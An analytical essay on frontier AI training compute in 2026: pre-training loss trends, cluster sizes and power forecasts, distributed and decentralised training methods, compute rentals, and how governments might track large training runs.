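Pre-training became important again in 2026. In April, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called a coming model "a new pre-train", according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*. In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

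OpenAI attributes the faster improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, but does not separate the two, so we cannot tell from the improvement how much larger clusters contributed. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, but the blogger thezvi doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

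No training compute figure appears to have been published yet for any individual closed frontier model of 2026. But in December Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the total includes reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

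A training run of 10²⁶ operations does not need a giant cluster. If each GPU sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is between the two speeds NVIDIA reported for DeepSeek-V3, about 12,000 GPUs could finish the run in 100 days. Reinforcement learning would require more GPUs, because chips that generate rollouts use little of their arithmetic capacity. Even several times as many GPUs would be far fewer than the largest clusters contain.

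Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, though the available figures are guesses and vary widely. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so it could exclude Mythos and Fable. Nesov considers a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Fable 5. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses about 10²⁷ for Mythos, based on Anthropic's total supply of compute.

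OpenAI seems to have used a much larger run to train its 2026 flagship. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra trained on 100,000 GPUs in Abilene for 90 to 120 days. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU, that would be 8 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. The 25,000 A100s that reportedly trained GPT-4 would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations if each sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second for 95 days. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, so Astra would have used four or five times as much as GPT-4.5. That fits Epoch AI's prediction, but the estimate for Astra is generous because it assumes that every GPU sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second on one model throughout.

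Meta's experience shows that a developer can become much more efficient and still want a larger cluster. Fortune (2026) reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model matched Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, but Meta still described Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder" towards larger models. Meta trained the successor to Muse Spark, Muse Wonder Full, at its Prometheus site. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, in the comparison that Hindustan Times published. Meta has not shown whether a smaller cluster could have done as well.

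Lockwood is probably right that developers can train very strong models without the largest clusters. His stronger claim, that larger clusters no longer lead to better models, looks less likely after GPT-6 Astra and the sharp fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss.

### Why developers are still building

Sunk cost might explain why Microsoft is finishing a site it bought in 2023, but it doesn't explain the contracts developers have signed since. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. From about the end of September, it also took on five-year leases worth another $125.2 billion for data centres under its own direction. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next model to use 400,000 GPUs at once, though he gives no date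 and his company sells the GPUs.

These purchases do not show that a single run needs a giant cluster. Anthropic spreads its work over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at most 27 per cent of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and at least 66 per cent went on training, research and internal use. A developer could spend that money on thousands of small experiments as easily as on one enormous run.

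### How much power the largest runs may need

In a report with EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. When it made the forecast, they drew a little over 100 megawatts. The estimate comes from three trends:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

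Training compute for the largest runs has grown 4 to 5 times a year, and the best chips have become about 40 per cent more efficient each year. Epoch AI expects run length to grow by only 10 to 20 per cent a year, because developers want results quickly and many runs already take more than 100 days. Using the middle of each range, the power needed for the largest runs would grow 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8, times a year. Epoch AI's own range for this growth is 2.2 to 2.9 times a year.

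If Lockwood is right that developers prefer short runs, they will need more power at any one time for the same amount of training. Finishing a run in a tenth of the time takes about ten times as many chips and ten times the power.

The forecast applies only to the largest runs. A run on 12,000 GPUs needs only about 22 megawatts at 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, the average in Meta's 150-megawatt cluster. Epoch AI did not model whether power companies could supply the larger amounts of power, and it is least confident about the top of its range.

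OpenAI's plans are large enough for a run of this size. It told investors it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and expected about 30 by 2030, according to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*. A run using a third of the 2030 capacity would draw about 10 gigawatts.

### How much time joining sites could save

Suppose power is the only limit on a developer that already has enough chips and money. Joining several sites triples the power available for one run, so the run can use three times as much compute. If compute for the largest runs otherwise grows fivefold a year, the time gained is:

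12 months × ln(3) / ln(5) = 8.2 months

The developer can therefore start a run of any given size about eight months earlier. Because compute grows exponentially, the time saved rises with the logarithm of the increase, so even a large increase saves a modest amount of time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly argues that losing a large share of their compute would set American developers back less than one might expect.

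AI as a whole would advance by less than eight months, because much of its progress comes from better algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* puts that share at perhaps 60 to 80 per cent. More training compute would then account for at most 20 to 40 per cent, so the eight months would be worth about 1.6 to 3.3 months of overall progress.

The eight-month figure also assumes that the developer's compute would have kept growing fivefold a year without joining sites. If its one site could get no more power, compute would grow only about 1.6 times a year (1.4 × 1.15), through more efficient chips and longer runs. Tripling the power by joining sites would then save about 28 months, so joining sites helps most when a developer cannot add power any other way.

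It is worth much less if something other than power is scarce. The table is still based on fivefold growth, and the 1.5-fold gains are illustrations rather than forecasts.

| Main limit | What happens when the sites are joined | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Compute triples | 8 months |
| Chips, with only enough for a 1.5-fold increase | Compute rises 1.5-fold | 3 months |
| Money, with nothing left to buy chips | Compute stays the same, or falls slightly to pay for the network | None |
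| Data or ideas, so that extra compute is less useful | Compute triples but does as much good as a 1.5-fold increase normally would | 3 months |

In April 2025, Epoch AI expected power to be harder to secure than chips or money. It projected that the leading supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI thought developers could probably get the chips and the money, but might have to spread training over several sites to get the power.

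Even if the world is short of chips, a rich developer may be able to get more by outbidding others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But other developers could not use the chips it bought, so the industry as a whole would gain less than the winning bidder.

Data and ideas may limit progress even when compute grows. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, but then gained more by applying a new training method to smaller models. A developer that had linked its sites in 2024 to train a model even larger than GPT-4.5 might have gained little.

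### When the joined chips already have other work

The power at the other sites may already be in use. Epoch AI says AI developers use roughly equal amounts of power for training, experiments and serving users. Suppose a developer has one site for each and joins all three for a 100-day run. The run gets three times the compute it would get from one site, worth 1.6 to 3.3 months of overall progress by the earlier estimate.

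But the experiments stop for 100 days. If algorithms stop improving as well, the developer loses 2.0 to 2.6 months of progress, since algorithms account for 60 to 80 per cent of the total. Overall, it gains about 1.3 months if their share is 60 per cent and loses a month if it is 80 per cent. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers can still analyse old results and develop new ideas, but tripling a training run does not necessarily speed up progress.

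Developers seem to understand this trade-off. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users.

Moving chips from serving users to training is expensive too. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion, nearly $7 for each dollar spent. It says customers want more computing than it can supply, so using those chips for training would cost it revenue that could pay for the next cluster. Training on night-time capacity avoids much of this conflict, but that capacity is available for only part of each run.

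### One jump or faster growth

Joining sites a single time makes each training run larger, but does not by itself make compute grow faster. Suppose a developer's compute would have been 1, 5 and 25 units in successive years. If joining sites triples it, the developer has 3, 15 and 75 units instead, and stays eight months ahead of its old path.

A higher growth rate builds a lead more slowly at first, but that lead has no such limit. If compute grew sixfold a year instead of fivefold, the developer would take about six years to reach three times the compute it would otherwise have had, and the lead would then keep increasing. Joining sites could produce this faster growth only if the developer kept adding power at new sites faster than it could have expanded an existing one. The developer would also need more chips and money every year, and the supply of both would eventually limit growth.

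It is hard to tell from one model whether progress has sped up lastingly or jumped once. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting security flaws. Todd warns in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump may reflect an unusually large increase in compute that Anthropic cannot keep repeating. Several models in a row would have to improve faster than the old trend to show a lasting change.

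A single jump could nevertheless lead to faster growth if the resulting model helped build the next one sooner. Anthropic claims this is already happening. It told investors that the compute it devotes to using Claude internally is "continuously accelerating" its development, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The company was preparing to sell shares, so it had reason to emphasise the effect. OpenAI attributes only a smaller part of its faster pre-training progress in 2026 to automation, although it thinks AI could produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027.

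## Who would control the compute, and what governments could still see

If dividing a run lets developers train larger models sooner, it matters who those developers are. A few companies may own most of the chips, a few sites may house them, a few developers may be able to assemble a frontier run, and a few suppliers may make the hardware. Dividing a run spreads it over more places, but may not change who owns, uses or supplies the chips.

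A few companies own most of the world's AI compute, and their share is growing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone had about a quarter.

Compute is much less concentrated by location. The largest data centres each hold about 300,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s that would match their chips' arithmetic speed). That is less than 2 per cent of the worldwide total of 15.7 million given in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

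Few developers have access to enough compute for a frontier run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceX's AI business 0.62 million. The estimates are rough, and the range for DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

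Chip supply is the most concentrated of all. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the data-centre GPU design market. Google's TPUs weaken Nvidia's position, but a developer that divides its training run still buys from the same few suppliers.

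*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes separate names for two arrangements that many writers, including Epoch AI, call "decentralised". In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run over several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many contributors provide the chips and nobody is in overall charge. A company that distributes its run keeps control of it, so access widens only if separate owners can pool their chips.

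### Pooling public supercomputers

DiLoCo and similar methods make pooling easier, because a learner can run on older chips at a modest site with a fairly slow link.

Training across sites is useful to academic researchers, who may get time on several public supercomputers but not enough on any one of them to train a large language model. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) combined Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States, which are up to 7,400 kilometres apart. Snellius has Nvidia H100s, and the other two have AMD chips. A central server merged the sites' weights as in DiLoCo and handed out the training text in small blocks. If a site went offline, the server gave its unfinished blocks to another site.

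The researchers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 20,000 steps and measured its perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). Snellius alone reached 28.2 in 5 hours 41 minutes. Training on LUMI and Snellius together was slower and gave a worse result, reaching 37.5 in 19 hours 48 minutes. The three-site run reached 34.7, but LUMI and Frontier dropped out and Snellius finished it alone.

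Converted to loss, 34.7 is about 6 per cent worse than the single-site result. Charles and colleagues found gaps of less than 1 per cent with two or four learners and a model of about this size, so DiLoCo itself probably explains only a small part of the difference. Their learners synchronised every 30 steps instead of every 100, and they had searched for the best settings. Palanciyan and colleagues' settings could clearly have been better, because a higher learning rate improved the single-site result to 24.5.

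The system was more successful at managing the machines. In a three-site run of almost 24 hours, sites dropped out four times, but the server had to reclaim only 1.2 per cent of the data blocks and did not lose or repeat any. Frontier processed more than five times as much text as Snellius, so giving each site an equal share in advance would have worked badly. Palanciyan and colleagues conclude that training across public machines is "operational rather than competitive".

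### Pooling data that cannot move

Institutions may also pool machines because their data has to stay where it is. Three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have built a system that trains one model on data from all three while sending only weights between them. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the laboratories tested it by continuing to train Llama 3 models with 1 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on public scientific papers, which were split evenly between the sites.

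Throughput for the 8-billion-parameter model rose almost in proportion to the number of machines, up to 32, on both Nvidia and AMD hardware. The first bottleneck was memory on the computer that merged the weights, since each copy of the largest model takes about 130 gigabytes. The laboratories have since moved the system to larger classified machines, including El Capitan, and used it to train on their own restricted data.

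The computation was small by frontier standards. Sandia National Laboratories (2026) put the collection of papers at about 2 billion tokens. One pass through it with the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/600,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Sandia chose the papers partly to compare joint training with training in one place, but Kotevska and colleagues report only speed. The project is good evidence that separate institutions can adapt a large model together, though training one from scratch is a much bigger job.

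Kotevska and colleagues also describe a test in which four US Department of Energy supercomputers, with more than 1,700 GPUs from three manufacturers, jointly fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry tasks. Each machine had a different set of tasks. After eight rounds of merging, the loss on test questions had fallen from 1.39 to 0.37, lower than any machine reached on its own data. The test did not include a model trained on all the data in one place, so it shows the benefit of sharing what each site learned but not how much keeping the sites apart reduced quality. It also relied on reserving time on all four machines at once. In a smaller test without reservations, waiting in the machines' queues could take up most of the time.

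Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training may have an advantage over large companies in access to private data. Owners who refuse to hand over conversations or vehicle data might agree to train a model on that data themselves. A privacy risk would remain, because Kotevska and colleagues warn that the weights and updates that leave a site can reveal some of the training data.

### Why the largest companies may gain most

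A large company can use the same methods far more easily because it already owns chips at many sites and does not have to negotiate with other owners. According to Kotevska and colleagues, federations most often fail because people and institutions do not coordinate, and contracts and approvals can delay them longer than the technology does.

The company may also have the network. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis saying that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. The large companies also developed much of the software, including DiLoCo. Kryś and colleagues expect them to quickly adopt any outside method that works better than their own, and think distributed training will probably help them get round power shortages and strengthen their lead.

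Small contributors face another obstacle because each DiLoCo learner has to hold a full copy of the model. For a trillion-parameter model, that would take the memory of 100 to 250 H100s. At the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3, a run as large as Grok 4's would occupy about 145,000 H100s for 100 days. If each contributor supplied 250, the run would need 580 learners, while Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo used at most 16.

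More learners also mean more computation. From Charles and colleagues' results, Epoch AI estimates that eight learners need about 1.5 times as much as one. It extends this to larger numbers by assuming that the penalty grows by the same factor with every eightfold increase:

penalty = 1.5^(log₈ M), for M learners

For 580 learners, the penalty is a factor of about 3.5. Supplying the extra computation would require more learners, which would raise the penalty again, until the total settled at about 2,700 learners and 4.7 times the computation. Nobody has tested the rule anywhere near this scale, and better ways of merging could reduce the penalty. Still, the rule shows why a few large learners are much easier to use than thousands of small ones.

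Contributors could instead split the model itself. Pluralis Research, a start-up, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with different layers on different machines, which let people whose machines had little memory take part. It compressed the activations passing between the machines by up to a hundredfold.

### How far training over the internet can grow

Pluralis, Prime Intellect, Nous Research and others want to connect enough chips over the internet to compete with the large companies. They have made rapid progress from a very low starting point. A home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that exchanging each update of DeepSeek-V3 at that speed would take about eight days with ordinary data parallelism, so its 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years.

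DiLoCo and compression make such training practical. Prime Intellect used both to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 performs about as well as a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same period trained with a similar amount of computation.

Epoch AI is optimistic that bandwidth will not prevent much larger runs. It doubts that anyone can gather enough chips. The largest internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 and the largest frontier runs about fivefold, so the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year. At the end of 2025, it was about a thousandfold:

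time to catch up = ln(1,000) / ln(20 / 5) = 5.0 years

Epoch AI gives five and a half years, probably because it used less rounded numbers. Either way, training over the internet would catch up around the end of the decade or soon after, but only if it kept growing 20-fold a year.

To see whether it could, Epoch AI looked at two other networks of computers with many owners. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' machines, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. Bitcoin's network pays its contributors, who have built about $30 billion of infrastructure. The table compares the size of the training run each network could support with that of the largest internet training run, about 6 × 10²³ operations.

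| Network of this size | Possible training run | Growth over the largest internet run | Time to get there at 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at its peak | 2 × 10²⁵ operations | About 35-fold | 1.2 years |
| AI chips and buildings worth as much as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10²⁷ operations | 5,000-fold | 2.8 years |

Epoch AI says that growth could continue at the present rate for three to six years, but by this arithmetic it would reach its limit sooner. That strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that internet training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Even a network that became as valuable as Bitcoin's would be well behind the frontier, because frontier runs growing fivefold a year would by then use about 16 times as much computation.

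Reinforcement learning is better suited to training over the internet, because the machines that generate rollouts exchange little data. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines for INTELLECT-2, and generating rollouts took four times as much computation as updating the model. But Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in one place.

Internet training could still be important even if it doesn't catch up with frontier data centres. Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, was the largest active network that Epoch AI found in December 2025, but it ran at about one three-hundredth of the speed of a frontier data centre. If such groups keep publishing their weights, people outside the large companies could get steadily better models to use and modify.

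### Renting from a competitor

A developer can also rent a large cluster. SpaceX built its Colossus data centres to train its own Grok models and now rents much of their capacity to rivals. Under the original agreements, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs and Google would pay $920 million a month for about 110,000, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's contracts have since grown, and Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026.

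Google has more AI compute than any other company, but it has still agreed to rent more from SpaceX. A spokesperson for Google's cloud business called the deal "bridge capacity" for a service that runs AI agents, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*. Meta also plans to sell spare capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business*.

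A developer can use the chips it rents, but their owner keeps considerable power. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX told investors that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting capacity there to Anthropic, and that either side could end the original agreements with 90 days' notice. GPT-6 Astra reportedly trained for 90 to 120 days, so a developer could lose its cluster before finishing a run of that length. SpaceX also depends on its customers, since one that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic provided 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Business Today reports that Anthropic can also leave with 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027.

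Rental prices may eventually help smaller developers. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says that large connected clusters are getting more expensive while groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs are getting cheaper, according to Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire*. He has an interest in making large clusters sound scarce. If he is right, buyers still pay extra for one large cluster, but prices are falling for the small groups that could serve as learners in a pooled training run.

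### What governments can count

Governments can track compute more easily than data or algorithms, because they can count chips but anyone can copy a file. Sastry and colleagues point out that frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings with a lot of power and cooling. Epoch AI could follow the construction of Meta's Prometheus from satellite images and public filings. Sales records from a small number of suppliers also show where most advanced chips go first.

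Seeing a site does not reveal who uses it or for what. An observer could watch Colossus II grow without learning which of its chips train Grok and which Anthropic uses. Sastry and colleagues therefore discuss requiring cloud companies and developers to report large training runs, and creating an international registry of chips. They disagree among themselves about which measures are desirable. They also warn that monitoring could expose private or commercial information and concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing.

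A rule can apply to a cluster's capacity, measured in operations per second, or to the total number of operations in a training run:

total operations = chips × operations per second per chip × time

At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, 10,000 chips perform 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days, and 1,000 chips take about 116 days. A rule based on a cluster's capacity might cover only the larger cluster, while a rule based on the total number of operations treats both runs alike.

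The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model can pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total, wherever the chips were. The total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, which the European Commission's 2025 guidelines also count. Computation spent on rollouts should count too, since its purpose is to improve the model before release. A developer that splits its run over ten sites therefore has the same duties as one that trains at a single site, and if the split makes training less efficient, the total goes up.

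The United States briefly had rules of both kinds. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters, and initially defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre. Such a definition is hard to apply when one cluster spreads over several buildings, as Prometheus does. Regulators could instead count all the chips an organisation can use for one training run.

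More efficient training may be a bigger problem for compute thresholds than splitting training across clusters is. California's 2025 law on frontier models also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than that, so a model can be among the best available and still fall below the threshold.

### Would divided training escape oversight?

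Even a well-designed threshold works only if someone knows the run took place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that most proposals for monitoring and enforcement assume large, identifiable clusters, and that this assumption is becoming less reliable. It says that if distributed training keeps growing, governments could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs.

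Kryś and colleagues are concerned about control as well as detection. A regulator can order a company to stop a training run, but in a network where contributors coordinate directly with one another, there may be nobody who can stop the run or answer for the result. They add that no training system was fully decentralised by mid-2025, although some developers were aiming for that.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that such fears are overstated for frontier models. According to the research they rely on, only about a dozen companies own data centres that could together supply enough compute for a frontier training run, even if the run is split across sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of compute. The sites would still be too big to build in secret,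 and connecting them would take large amounts of new fibre.

The argument about fibre has weakened because a run that uses Decoupled DiLoCo needs far less bandwidth between sites. Transformer itself notes that reinforcement learning could reduce the need for both large sites and new fibre. The argument about chips still holds, since neither method lets a developer train the same model with fewer chips. Kryś and colleagues likewise expect export controls on chips to remain useful.

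Chip purchases are also a better guide than site size. About 12,000 GPUs could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, and they would fit in a small AI data centre. But at the prices in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, their racks would cost roughly half a billion dollars. Few organisations can spend that much on AI chips, and the sellers and cloud companies would have records of the deal.

Governments would find it harder to regulate models well below the frontier. A volunteer network the size of Folding@home could in principle train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. But the Act places its duties on a provider, and regulators might struggle to find one among thousands of contributors. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects set a minimum size for the models governments can regulate through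 large data centres.

Whether that matters depends on how dangerous those models are. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralised training by the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with other models. They argue that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised training stays far enough behind the frontier for defences to be ready in time.
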